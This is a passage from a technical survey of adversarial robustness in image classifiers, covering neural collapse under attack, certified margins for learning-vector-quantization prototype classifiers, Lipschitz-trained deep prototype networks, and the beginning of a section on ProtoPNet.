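They used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that flips its label. They ran it on 100 test images for each of the 21 combinations of dataset and network, and divided the size of each change by the size of the image. This ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch. The mean is almost ten times the median, so a few combinations must account for most of the average gain.

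This is weak evidence that collapse causes robustness. Other properties of the networks also change late in training, and DeepFool may have been worse at finding small adversarial perturbations for the later networks. Even a real improvement is of little use if the smallest successful perturbation is still within an ordinary attack budget.

### Leaping between clusters

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, directly tested how attacks affect the clusters. They trained VGG and ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, long enough for collapse to occur, then attacked them with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Their main experiments attacked the training images because collapse is defined on those images.

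The attack reduced accuracy to zero on images the networks had fitted perfectly. Su and colleagues found that the attacked images no longer clustered by true class, but a pattern reappeared when they grouped the images by the label the network now gave. For example, the mean of the images mislabelled as trucks lay in almost the same direction as the mean of the real trucks. They call this "cluster leaping". The attack only pushed images away from the correct label, so it could have left them in the empty space between clusters.

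They then ran a targeted attack that made the classifier label every image as the next class on the list, so that airplanes were labeled as automobiles and automobiles as birds. The means of the attacked classes were again separated by the widest possible equal angles, and they pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the original means of the target classes. However, their distances from the overall average varied, and the images were spread more loosely around their class means.

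Su and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to each colour value, which moves an image about as far as the attack could. The clusters hardly changed. This fits the theory of Papyan and colleagues, which concerned random noise, and shows that the effect of such noise is a poor predictor of the effect of an attack of the same size.

### Why tight clusters are not sufficient

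*CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) proves that insufficiently tight clusters are not a general explanation for these networks' vulnerability to attack. The proof uses four images of two pixels each. The first pixel is 1/4 in one class and 3/4 in the other. A simple network can turn this pixel into a feature that is positive for the first class, negative for the second, and changes sign at 1/2. An attacker then has to change the pixel by 1/4 to flip a label.

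We can now add a narrow spike to the feature right beside each training image, large enough to reverse the feature's sign. The spike is zero at the training images, so their features, class means, scores and loss stay the same. But an attacker only has to reach the spike, which can be as close to the image as we like. So cluster measurements on clean images cannot guarantee any robustness, however good they are. Real networks need not contain such spikes, but the ordinary training loss does not penalise them.

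Alqithami also trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with and without a penalty on loose classes. The penalty raised clean accuracy from 71.5% to 73.4%. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.010% without the penalty and 0.003% with it. The experiment adds less than the proof does, because the classes were never close to collapse. In a matching set of runs, the penalty only lowered the ratio of within-class to between-class spread from about 4 to about 1.6.

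Researchers still disagree about which geometry to aim for. *3D-ANC* (2025) proposes equal angles between class centres as a defence for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds. *CCAR* (2026) argues that this arrangement is the wrong target because it mixes all the feature dimensions. It proposes separate blocks of features instead, with nearly empty margins meant to absorb an attack. The spike argument applies to any arrangement of clean features, so neither geometry is enough for robustness by itself.

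### Robust networks with and without collapse

Su and colleagues also trained the same kinds of network adversarially, until the networks labelled every attacked training image correctly. This time, clean and attacked images of a class stayed clustered around the same mean, though the attacked ones were more spread out. Picking the class with the nearest mean gave a classifier that was robust on these images.

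Adversarial training uses attacked images as the training images, so their collapse is the same phenomenon seen in ordinary training and does not show that collapse made these networks robust. On test images, robust accuracy was below 40%, and the attacked images no longer formed the equal-angle arrangement. Some structure can still carry over to new images. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* plots the features of attacked test images in a small network, and they lie close to the prototypes learned from clean images.

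Su and colleagues found much weaker collapse with TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. Although they drove both parts of its loss close to zero, collapse was about ten times weaker than with plain adversarial training, for both clean and attacked images, and the class means did not approach equal angles. The comparison by Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues showed that TRADES networks are nevertheless about as robust as those given plain adversarial training.

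So collapse isn't necessary for robustness. A robust network must keep attacked images on the correct side of the class boundaries, but it doesn't have to shrink each class to a point.

A more relevant measure is how far an attack moves an image's features relative to the usual distance between two images. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured this in 48 small networks trained on handwritten digits, using a three-dimensional map of the features. None of the adversarially trained networks showed more movement than the undefended ones under the same attack.

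Ismalej and colleagues emphasise that movement and robust accuracy can rank defences in opposite orders. Most of that disagreement seems to come from how they measured robust accuracy. They tested each network on the kind of attack it was trained against, and some attacks were much weaker than others. At one budget, the undefended network lost 23.2 points of accuracy to one attack and only 5.5 to another. When the networks faced the same strong attack, both measures gave the same order:

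| Network | Accuracy lost (points) | Relative movement of features |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| Trained on a weaker attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| Trained on this attack | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Training on the weaker attack brought over half of the reduction in feature movement but only a quarter of the gain in accuracy. This makes sense because a label changes only when the features cross a boundary, and a shorter move may still cross it. The attacks took only a single step, and larger networks or stronger attacks might give different results.

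### Are the early layers robust?

Su and colleagues also calculated class means at the network's earlier layers. In an ordinarily trained network, picking the nearest class mean in an early layer gave the correct label for about 40% of attacked images, while the network's own output was wrong on nearly all of them.

The 40% accuracy may not reflect hidden robustness, because the attack targeted the output of the whole network. For a classifier built on an early layer, these images are closer to a transfer attack, which is usually much weaker than a direct one. The proper test would be to run PGD against the early-layer classifier itself, which Su and colleagues do not report. Without that test, 40% is only an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy under direct attack, and probably a loose one.

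The result is more useful for showing where in the network the attack takes effect. In the early layers, clean and attacked images formed nearly the same clusters. Later layers magnified the small difference until the attacked image's features had moved to another class.

### Collapse on new images

The class means of a collapsed network describe its training images much better than new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them for several networks on five image datasets. This ratio fell close to zero on the training images in many cases, but never on the test images. Su and colleagues found the same, and adversarial training and TRADES weakened collapse on test images even further.

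Even on training images, collapse is often partial, and many networks in practical use have probably never collapsed. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that in the original measurements by Papyan and colleagues, the ratio of spread within classes to spread between them was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse within the usual length of training on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, or on two text datasets.

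That may be a good thing, because collapse removes differences within a class. Hui and colleagues describe a network trained only to separate animals from objects, with five kinds of image in each group. If it collapsed completely on all images, every animal would have the same features, as would every object, and no later classifier using those features could exceed 20% accuracy on the ten kinds. They then trained real networks on coarse classes like these, retrained them on the finer ones, and found that networks that had collapsed more before retraining did worse afterwards.

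## Nearest-prototype classifiers with a provable margin

Well-placed class centres do not guarantee robustness if the network can magnify small changes to an image when mapping it to feature space. One solution is to drop the network, store the prototypes as images, and compare each input with them directly, using the same kind of distance that defines the attack budget. A short proof then shows that every correctly classified image has a radius within which no attack can succeed. These classifiers have poor accuracy on colour photographs, so researchers have tried to reintroduce the network while keeping the proof.

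### Learning vector quantization

Teuvo Kohonen introduced *learning vector quantization*, or LVQ, in the 1980s. Each class has one or more prototypes, and each prototype is a list of numbers with the same length as the list that represents an image. A new image gets the label of the closest prototype. For each training image in turn, the algorithm moves the nearest prototype of the right class closer to the image and the nearest prototype of a wrong class further away. A version called LVQ2.1 does this only for images close to the boundary between the two prototypes.

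In 1995, Sato and Yamada, in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, explained why prototypes trained this way tend to drift apart. Each step was proportional to the distance between prototype and image. The wrong prototype is usually the more distant one, so the pushes outweigh the pulls. Their generalized version, GLVQ, minimises a loss based on the relative difference of the two distances:

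$$\mu(x) = \frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

Here $d^+$ is the distance from the image to the nearest prototype of its own class, and $d^-$ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The value of $\mu$ lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the predicted label is correct. The pull on the right prototype is $d^-/d^+$ times as strong as the push on the wrong one. If $d^+$ is 2 and $d^-$ is 6, $\mu$ is −0.5 and the pull is three times as strong as the push. Sato and Yamada also passed $\mu$ through an S-shaped function, so that images near a boundary influence the prototypes most.

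GLVQ had an error rate of 0.05% on 500 printed Chinese characters in 13 fonts, with one prototype per character. The error rate was 0.11% for LVQ2.1 and 0.23% when each prototype was the average of its class. Even in this easy task, the class average was not the best prototype for telling a class from the others.

### Half the difference of two distances

The robustness guarantee follows from the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose an attacker moves a correctly labelled image $x$ to $x'$, a distance of $r$. The distance to the nearest right prototype $w^+$ can grow by at most $r$, and the distance to any wrong prototype $w$ can shrink by at most $r$:

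$$\|x'-w^+\| \le d^+ + r, \qquad \|x'-w\| \ge d^- - r$$

The right prototype is still closer than every wrong one as long as $d^+ + r < d^- - r$. So the label cannot change while

$$r < m = \frac{d^- - d^+}{2}$$

With distances of 2 and 6, the safe radius $m$ is 2. This radius is usually called the *hypothesis margin* because researchers first defined it as how far every prototype (the "hypothesis") can move, with the image fixed, without changing the label. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (2020), proved that it is also a lower bound on the size of any successful attack. Voráček and Hein, in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022), showed that the triangle inequality is the only property of the distance that the proof requires.

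This argument doesn't use an attack algorithm, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result. The calculation also adds little computation, since the classifier has to compute the distances anyway. Saralajew and colleagues compare it with randomized smoothing, which certifies neural networks by classifying many noisy copies of an image. Smoothing took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image, and GLVQ could certify the whole test set in that time.

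However, the guarantee holds only for the distance that the classifier uses. Dividing an $\ell_2$ margin by the square root of the number of colour values gives a guarantee against attacks that may change every value a little. For CIFAR-10 the divisor is about 55, so an $\ell_2$ margin of 0.5 covers only about 2 of the usual 8 steps per colour value.

The half-difference can also be much too cautious. With the $\ell_2$ distance, the boundary between two prototypes is a flat surface halfway between them, and the exact distance from the image to that surface is

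$$\frac{(d^-)^2-(d^+)^2}{2\,\|w^+-w^-\|} = m\cdot\frac{d^+ + d^-}{\|w^+-w^-\|}$$

The fraction on the right is at least 1, again by the triangle inequality, and equals 1 only if the image lies on the line between the two prototypes. Real images usually lie far from that line. If the prototypes are 5 apart and the image is 6 from one and 7 from the other, half the difference between the image's two distances is 0.5, but the boundary is 1.3 away.

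The exact calculation is harder with several prototypes per class, because an image that crosses one boundary may still be nearest to another prototype of its own class. Voráček and Hein solved this as an optimisation problem, which took about half a second per image for $\ell_2$ attacks. They also excluded attacks that would push pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. For one of their classifiers, the average half-difference was 0.39 and the average exact radius was 1.99.

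### Certified accuracy on digits and photographs

Both groups tested their classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The table gives accuracies as percentages and budgets for pixel values from 0 to 1. "Tangent GLVQ" replaces each prototype with a learned family of images, made by adding any mixture of learned variations to a base picture. PNPC is the classifier of Voráček and Hein, who trained the prototypes to increase their tighter bound directly.

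| Classifier | Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, Saralajew and colleagues | MNIST | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 96.3 | 79.4 |
| GLVQ, Saralajew and colleagues | MNIST | $\ell_2$, 1.58 | 95.8 | 34.4 |
| Tangent GLVQ, Saralajew and colleagues | MNIST | $\ell_2$, 1.58 | 97.1 | 44.7 |
| PNPC, Voráček and Hein | MNIST | $\ell_2$, 1.58 | 97.3 | 73.0 |
| GLVQ, Saralajew and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 40.7 | 20.4 |
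| GLVQ, Saralajew and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 48.6 | 38.1 |
| Tangent GLVQ, Saralajew and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 59.5 | 44.0 |
| PNPC, Voráček and Hein | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 49.2 | 41.9 |

The 34.4% in the second row is low mostly because the proof underestimates the classifier's robustness. When Voráček and Hein computed the exact radii for that classifier, its certified accuracy was 67.1%. Their own classifier, with 4,000 prototypes in total, reached 73.0%, compared with 62.8% for the best neural network in their comparison that had a deterministic guarantee.

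The result depends on how changes to the image are measured, though. For $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, the best certified networks in the same comparison reached about 93%, well above any prototype classifier.

On CIFAR-10, the proofs are nearly tight, but the classifiers are poor. In the $\ell_\infty$ test, the classifier labelled 20.5% of images correctly under PGD and the guarantee covered 20.4%, so a better proof could add only about 0.1 percentage points. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 labels more than 80% of clean images correctly and nearly half under AutoAttack at the same budget, though without a guarantee. Storing a few hundred images per class doesn't help much, because two photographs of cats can differ in almost every pixel, and either may be closer to a photograph of a dog on the same sofa.

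Storing prototypes as pictures is not sufficient for robustness either. Saralajew and colleagues also trained prototypes with the cross-entropy loss, using squared distances to compute class probabilities. This version had a higher clean accuracy on MNIST, 98.3%, and PGD reduced it to zero. A likely reason is that the loss depends on differences between squared distances, which factor as

$$(d^-)^2-(d^+)^2 = (d^-+d^+)(d^--d^+)$$

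Training can make the first factor large by moving all the prototypes far from the images, which lowers the loss without widening the margin. GLVQ divides by the sum of the distances, so moving the prototypes this way does not lower its loss.

Because the margin takes so little computation, a system can also use it to reject suspicious images. If an image's margin is above the attack budget, no attack within that budget can have changed its label, so the system accepts the image and rejects the others. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, this rule rejected about 20% of genuine test images. Many of the rejected 9s were close to a prototype of a 4, a confusion that people would understand.

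### A guarantee in a perceptual distance

Voráček and Hein tried to solve the CIFAR-10 problem by replacing pixel distance with LPIPS, a *perceptual distance*. LPIPS compares two images by their features in a fixed neural network, and it agrees with people's similarity judgements better than pixel distances do. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the half-difference still gives a guarantee: no change to the image with an LPIPS distance below it can alter the predicted class.

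Clean accuracy rose to 80.3%. At the perceptual budget used for comparison with an earlier adversarially trained network, 40.5% of images had a guarantee, and 70.3% were still correctly labelled under an attack designed for perceptual distance. The earlier network labelled 9.8% correctly under attack.

The same classifier had almost no robustness to ordinary pixel attacks. Its accuracy was 49% when each colour value could change by up to 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. At 8/255 the attack changed the label of every image, including the 40.5% with a guarantee. The guarantee still holds, so the attacked versions of those images must lie outside the guaranteed perceptual radius, although a person would barely notice the change. A perceptual distance that matches human judgement on ordinary pairs of images can therefore fail to match it on images chosen by an attacker.

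### A network of soft prototypes

GLVQ lets only the nearest prototypes decide. A *radial-basis-function network* adds up evidence from all of them, with each prototype's influence fading as the image gets further away. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, designed a network of this kind and proved a robustness guarantee for it. Its prototypes, called components, do not belong to any one class. Component $w_k$ responds to an image with a strength between 0 and 1:

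$$q_k(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-w_k\|}{\sigma_k}\right)$$

where $\sigma_k$ controls how quickly the response fades. Each class then has a set of weights $b_{ck}$ that add up to one, and a number $r_{ck}$ that determines whether the component's presence or its absence counts as evidence:

$$p_c(x) = \sum_k b_{ck}\big[r_{ck}\,q_k(x) + (1-r_{ck})(1-q_k(x))\big]$$

Class $c$ requires the component to be present if $r_{ck}$ is 1 and absent if $r_{ck}$ is 0. For example, a bird without a cardinal's broad beak is more likely to be a flycatcher.

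The guarantee is easiest to derive when only presence counts. Moving the image by $\epsilon$ changes each distance by at most $\epsilon$, so it changes each response by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest of the $\sigma_k$. The right class's score can shrink by that factor while a wrong class's score grows by it. The label is therefore safe against a wrong class $c$ as long as

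$$\epsilon < \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\ln\frac{p_y(x)}{p_c(x)}$$

where $y$ is the right class. The full theorem also covers absent components, and a variant of it covers squared distances. Saralajew and colleagues used squared distances in their MNIST experiments, with a budget of 1.0 in the $\ell_2$ measure:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, two prototypes per class | 80.5 | 59.6 | 32.3 |
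| Component network | 87.4 | 68.1 | 0.2 |
| Component network, trained for the guarantee | 87.8 | 62.8 | 15.2 |
| Component network with tangent distance | 95.9 | 84.5 | 0.0 |

The classifier that did best under AutoAttack has no certified accuracy, and training for the guarantee raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack. The proof applies the triangle inequality several times, and each use loosens the bound, so the true robust accuracies are probably much closer to the AutoAttack figures. That would fit what Voráček and Hein found when they recalculated GLVQ's guarantee. But Saralajew and colleagues say they do not know why even the networks without special training resist the attack so well, and a more specialised attack might lower the figures.

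The guarantee covers only the shallow version of the network, which compares images pixel by pixel. Saralajew and colleagues also put their components on top of a deep feature extractor and reached high accuracy on photographs of birds, cars and pets. For this deep version, the theorem bounds how far the features can move without changing the prediction, but it does not bound how far a small change to the picture can move the features. For a similar reason, they call deep prototype networks only "partially interpretable", since we can see which component was close but not why the extractor placed the image there.

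### Dividing the margin by the stretch

To carry the guarantee back from features to pictures, we need a limit on how much the feature extractor $\phi$ can magnify a change. Suppose that for every altered image $x'$ near $x$,

$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\| \le L\,\|x'-x\|$$

$L$ is called a *Lipschitz constant*. If the features have margin $m$ and the picture moves by less than $m/L$, the features move by less than $m$ and the label stays the same, so the safe radius in the picture is $m/L$. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen state this theorem in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) and call it "admittedly, somewhat trivial", but it shows precisely what the defences based on distant class centres lacked.

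Two networks can arrange the features and prototypes for an image in the same way and still have different safe radii. In the earlier example, the features are at distance 2 from the nearest right prototype and 6 from the nearest wrong one, so the margin is 2. If $L$ is 4, the safe radius is 0.5, the usual $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10. If $L$ is 40, the radius is 0.05, a tenth of that budget.

As with the bound of Hess and colleagues, rescaling the features does not increase this radius, but the radius depends only on where the original image lies, not on where the attacker moves it.

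Computing the smallest valid $L$ is intractable even for networks with two layers. An upper bound is easy to get by multiplying together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a change, but for an ordinary network this product is usually far too large to be useful. Training only to make $L$ small does not work either, because a network that gives every image the same features has $L = 0$ and cannot classify anything.

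### Three heads and two kinds of training

Khan and colleagues tried to keep the stretch small with an extra penalty during training. For each training image $x$, they made a neighbour $y$ by adding random noise, and penalised the network if the features had moved too far:

$$\max\big(0,\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|^2 - L^2\|x-y\|^2\big)$$

They set $L$ to 0.032 and gave the penalty ten times the weight of the ordinary loss. This *Lipschitz training* takes much less computation than adversarial training, since it needs one additional pass through the network instead of a full attack.

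The experiment paired each of two feature extractors, one with the penalty and one without, with three classification heads (the last stage, which turns features into a label). The heads were an ordinary linear layer, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between classes to leave a wide gap, and GLVQ with one prototype per class. Khan and colleagues trained each extractor for 50 epochs with the linear head, froze it, and then fitted the SVM and GLVQ heads to its features. They stored each GLVQ prototype as an image, initialized it with a random training image, and adjusted its pixels through the frozen network.

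They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, which they reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The networks were small, with two or three convolutional layers. All results are averages over five splits of the training data. The table shows the percentage of clean images that each combination labelled correctly:

| Head | Extractor | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
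|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Standard | 98.2 | 79.0 | 73.2 |
| SVM | Standard | 98.3 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| GLVQ | Standard | 97.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| Linear | Lipschitz | 98.4 | 76.3 | 65.2 |
| SVM | Lipschitz | 98.5 | 76.8 | 68.4 |
| GLVQ | Lipschitz | 98.1 | 76.5 | 67.2 |

The penalty did not lower accuracy on MNIST, but it lowered it by two to three points on CIFAR-10 and eight to ten on Imagenette. Some of the drop on Imagenette may come from stopping training early, since the penalty slowed learning and every network trained for 50 epochs.

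On MNIST, GLVQ combined with Lipschitz training was clearly the most robust. When PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.20, this combination kept about 53% accuracy, while all three heads on the standard extractor fell to almost zero. Under FGSM, an attack that takes a single large step, it kept about 81% at the same limit and 43% at 0.40.

Khan and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that flips the label. Of the three attacks, this is the most relevant to the theorem, which also uses $\ell_2$ distances, whereas the PGD and FGSM budgets limit each pixel separately. For GLVQ on MNIST, Lipschitz training raised the average change needed from 1.57 to 2.93. On Imagenette, the average rose from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, it stayed at 0.194.

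On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz training did not improve the measure that the theorem is about, and the average successful attack needed well under half the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. In the PGD tests on colour images, GLVQ with Lipschitz training did best on CIFAR-10, but the SVM with Lipschitz training did better over most of the useful range on Imagenette. Khan and colleagues' accounts of the linear and SVM heads are hard to reconcile. They write in their results that the penalty clearly helped these heads on colour images at small budgets, but in their discussion that the improvement was confined to MNIST.

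### The limit that training did not enforce

When Khan and colleagues tested the networks on the same kind of noisy pairs used in training, the networks exceeded the stretch limit on 25% of pairs on MNIST, 55% on Imagenette and 95% on CIFAR-10, where the average stretch was 2.5 times the limit. They therefore do not claim a certified radius for any image, and describe their results as empirical throughout.

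A heavier penalty reduced the violations but lowered accuracy. At ten times the weight, 40% of CIFAR-10 pairs still violated the limit, and clean accuracy fell to 67%. On Imagenette, violations fell to 13% and accuracy to 31%.

A network with no violations on these pairs could still be very vulnerable, because random noise is a poor test of the worst case. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a random change to it is almost at right angles to any particular direction. Suppose an extractor stretched changes in one direction by a factor of 1.77 and ignored all the others. It would scale a typical random change by a factor of only 0.032, the limit that Khan and colleagues chose, while an attacker could use the full 1.77. Su and colleagues had seen the same contrast between noise and attacks in collapsed networks.

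Another weakness of the absolute limit is that a network can satisfy it by shrinking all its features. This shrinks the margins by the same factor and leaves the safe radius unchanged. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that both quantities shrink together. They also found that setting $L$ to 0.032 had nearly the same effect on training as setting it to zero. The penalty therefore seems to generally discourage the network from reacting to noise, which may well be useful, but it does not hold the network to a chosen limit.

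### How much the attacks can tell

Without a certificate, the robustness figures depend on how strong the attacks were. PGD took 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on the other datasets, from one random starting point per image. More starting points could only lower the reported accuracies. Khan and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which they list as a limitation of their study.

The loss used to attack the GLVQ heads divides by the sum of the distances, so unlike cross-entropy it does not depend on the scale of the features. This makes the rounding problem that protected the Max-Mahalanobis classifier less likely. But the loss has the same imbalance that makes GLVQ training stable. When an image is near its own prototype, the attack mostly pushes the features away from that prototype and only weakly pulls them towards a wrong one. As with the Max-Mahalanobis classifier, moving away from the correct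 prototype need not change the label, so an attack that aims at each wrong prototype in turn would be a better test.

The 53% on MNIST is therefore an upper bound, and it is low compared with what can be proved for simpler classifiers. Voráček and Hein recalculated the guarantee of the pixel-based GLVQ classifier and found that it covered 80.8% of MNIST images at the larger budget of 0.30. This classifier's clean accuracy was 96.3%, less than two points below that of the version with a deep extractor and Lipschitz training.

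In April 2026, an earlier version of the study, Khalid and Paaßen's *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, reported that GLVQ with Lipschitz training was the most robust combination on all three datasets. It used only FGSM and set $L$ to 1. The later study found that limits above about 0.7 have almost no effect on training, since ordinary networks already satisfy them on noisy pairs. Khan and colleagues also disclose that in preliminary runs with $L = 1$ they had mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack tried to increase. Part of the attack therefore went into raising the penalty instead of causing errors, which made the networks look much more robust than they were. They don't say whether the April figures came from those runs, but the matching value of $L$ is a reason to set those figures aside.

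### What the prototypes contribute

Khan and colleagues conclude that the choice of head mattered more than the Lipschitz penalty. Even without the penalty, GLVQ was more robust than the linear and SVM heads on the same features. They attribute this to the margin, which they say a linear head with softmax lacks.

This explanation cannot be quite right, because a GLVQ head with one prototype per class is equivalent to a linear head with suitable weights. Dividing an image's distance to a linear head's boundary by $L$ also gives a safe radius. Any real difference must come from where GLVQ training put the boundaries. Part of the measured difference may come from the attacks, since PGD used the GLVQ loss against GLVQ and cross-entropy against the other two heads.

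Results for networks with a proven stretch limit and no prototypes support this view. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Voráček and Hein, the best of these networks had 77.4% clean accuracy and 60.7% certified accuracy at the $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255, compared with about 49% and 42% for the pixel-based prototype classifiers. Putting a GLVQ head on such a network would be a more promising way to get a deep prototype classifier with a real guarantee than penalising stretch on random noise.

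Prototypes could still help explain a classifier's decisions, because a GLVQ head can show the stored picture nearest to the input. Khan and colleagues count robustness as part of interpretability, arguing that a classifier people can understand should change its label only when a person would. Their best model came fairly close on MNIST, where it failed mainly on digits that had become hard to read, but on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette it changed its label on pictures a person would still recognise. Showing the nearest picture also leaves out the most important step, because the network measures nearness by its features and not by anything visible in the two pictures. Khalid and Paaßen say that only user studies can show how interpretable the classifier remains when a deep extractor comes between the image and its prototypes.

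## ProtoPNet: classifying birds by resemblance to stored image parts

ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network", labels a bird by how closely parts of its photograph match stored *part prototypes*. These are the features of small patches of training photographs, such as patches showing a head or a wing bar. ProtoPNet can show the user the matching pairs. Bird species often differ only in details. A clay-colored sparrow looks much like a Brewer's sparrow, so a stored picture of a whole sparrow does little to explain why a classifier chose one species over the other. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented ProtoPNet as a network whose explanations are part of its computation rather than produced afterwards.

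### A digit classifier that draws its prototypes

Several of the same researchers had already built a simpler version for handwritten digits. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses a 784-pixel digit into 40 numbers, and the decoder turns 40 numbers back into a picture. The classifier stores 15 prototypes, each also made of 40 numbers, so the decoder can turn them into pictures.

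To label a digit, the classifier computes the squared distance from the image to each of the 15 prototypes and takes a weighted sum of these distances for each class. For example, the prototype that looks like an 8 has a weight of −20.45 for the class "8", so an image far from this prototype gets a very low score for that class.

The training loss has four terms. Two penalise wrong labels and poor reconstructions by the autoencoder. The other two pull every prototype close to some training image and every training image close to some prototype. When Li and colleagues trained a similar network on pictures of cars without the term that ties prototypes to training images, the drawn prototypes no longer looked like real pictures. Without the term that ties training images to prototypes, some prototypes became near-copies of each other. With all four terms, the digit classifier reached 99.22%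 accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size.

Li and colleagues describe the explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes". This is true of the full list of 15 distances and their weights, but a user will mostly look at the nearest prototype, which does not decide the label alone. For example, one prototype looks like a 2, but its weights for the classes "7" and "8" are stronger than its weight for "2".

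Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, used this gap to try to change the explanation while keeping the label the same. They ran a PGD attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack moved each digit away from the prototypes of its own class and towards the others, with a penalty for changing the label. One handwritten 2 started at a distance of 0.23 from a prototype of a 2. After the attack, its nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, and the nearest prototype of a 2 was at 1.12, but the classifier still labelled it a 2.

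After the attack, the nearest prototype was a wrong digit in four of the five examples that Zheng and colleagues show, while the fifth, a 7, was still closest to a 7. Over the whole test set, attacked digits were about as far from the prototypes of their own class as from those of the nearest other class. This kind of attack cannot work on the GLVQ classifiers of the previous section, because the nearest prototype always determines their label.

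### From photograph to score

Chen and colleagues write that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural images, so ProtoPNet has no decoder. Each of its prototypes copies the features of a patch from a training image, and that patch is used to show what the prototype represents.

ProtoPNet's feature extractor takes a 224 by 224 pixel photograph and produces a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of 128, 256 or 512 features at each of the 49 positions. Each position corresponds roughly to one region of the photograph. A prototype is a list of the same length, so the network can compare it with the list at every position. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of bird photographs, for a total of 2,000.

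The similarity between a photograph and prototype $p_j$ is

$$s_j = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|^2+\epsilon}$$

where $z$ runs over the 49 positions. Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite, not an attack budget. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6. The maximum keeps the best match and throws away its position.

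For each class, the last layer multiplies every similarity by a weight and adds up the results. The following example uses invented numbers for two species with two prototypes each.

| Prototype | Similarity to the photograph | Weight for "robin" | Weight for "thrush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin's breast | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Robin's head | 2.5 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Thrush's breast | 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Thrush's head | 2.0 | 0 | 1.2 |

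The score for "robin" is 4.4 + 2.25 − 0.15 = 6.5, and the score for "thrush" is −0.5 + 1.5 + 2.4 = 3.4. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 96% and 4%. The match with the robin's breast contributes 4.4 points and is the main reason for the label. But the sum would be the same if the similarity of 4.0 came from the bird's tail or from a leaf behind it, because the last layer doesn't receive the match's position in the image.

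In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a stored woodpecker head and 4.392 to a stored wing. To show the user where a match is, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle containing the top 5% of values.

### Three stages of training

Nobody tells ProtoPNet where the heads and wings are. It learns from species labels alone, in three stages that can be repeated.

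In the first stage, the feature extractor and the prototypes learn together while the last layer stays fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus two weighted terms, a cluster cost and a separation cost:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \|z-p_j\|^2$$

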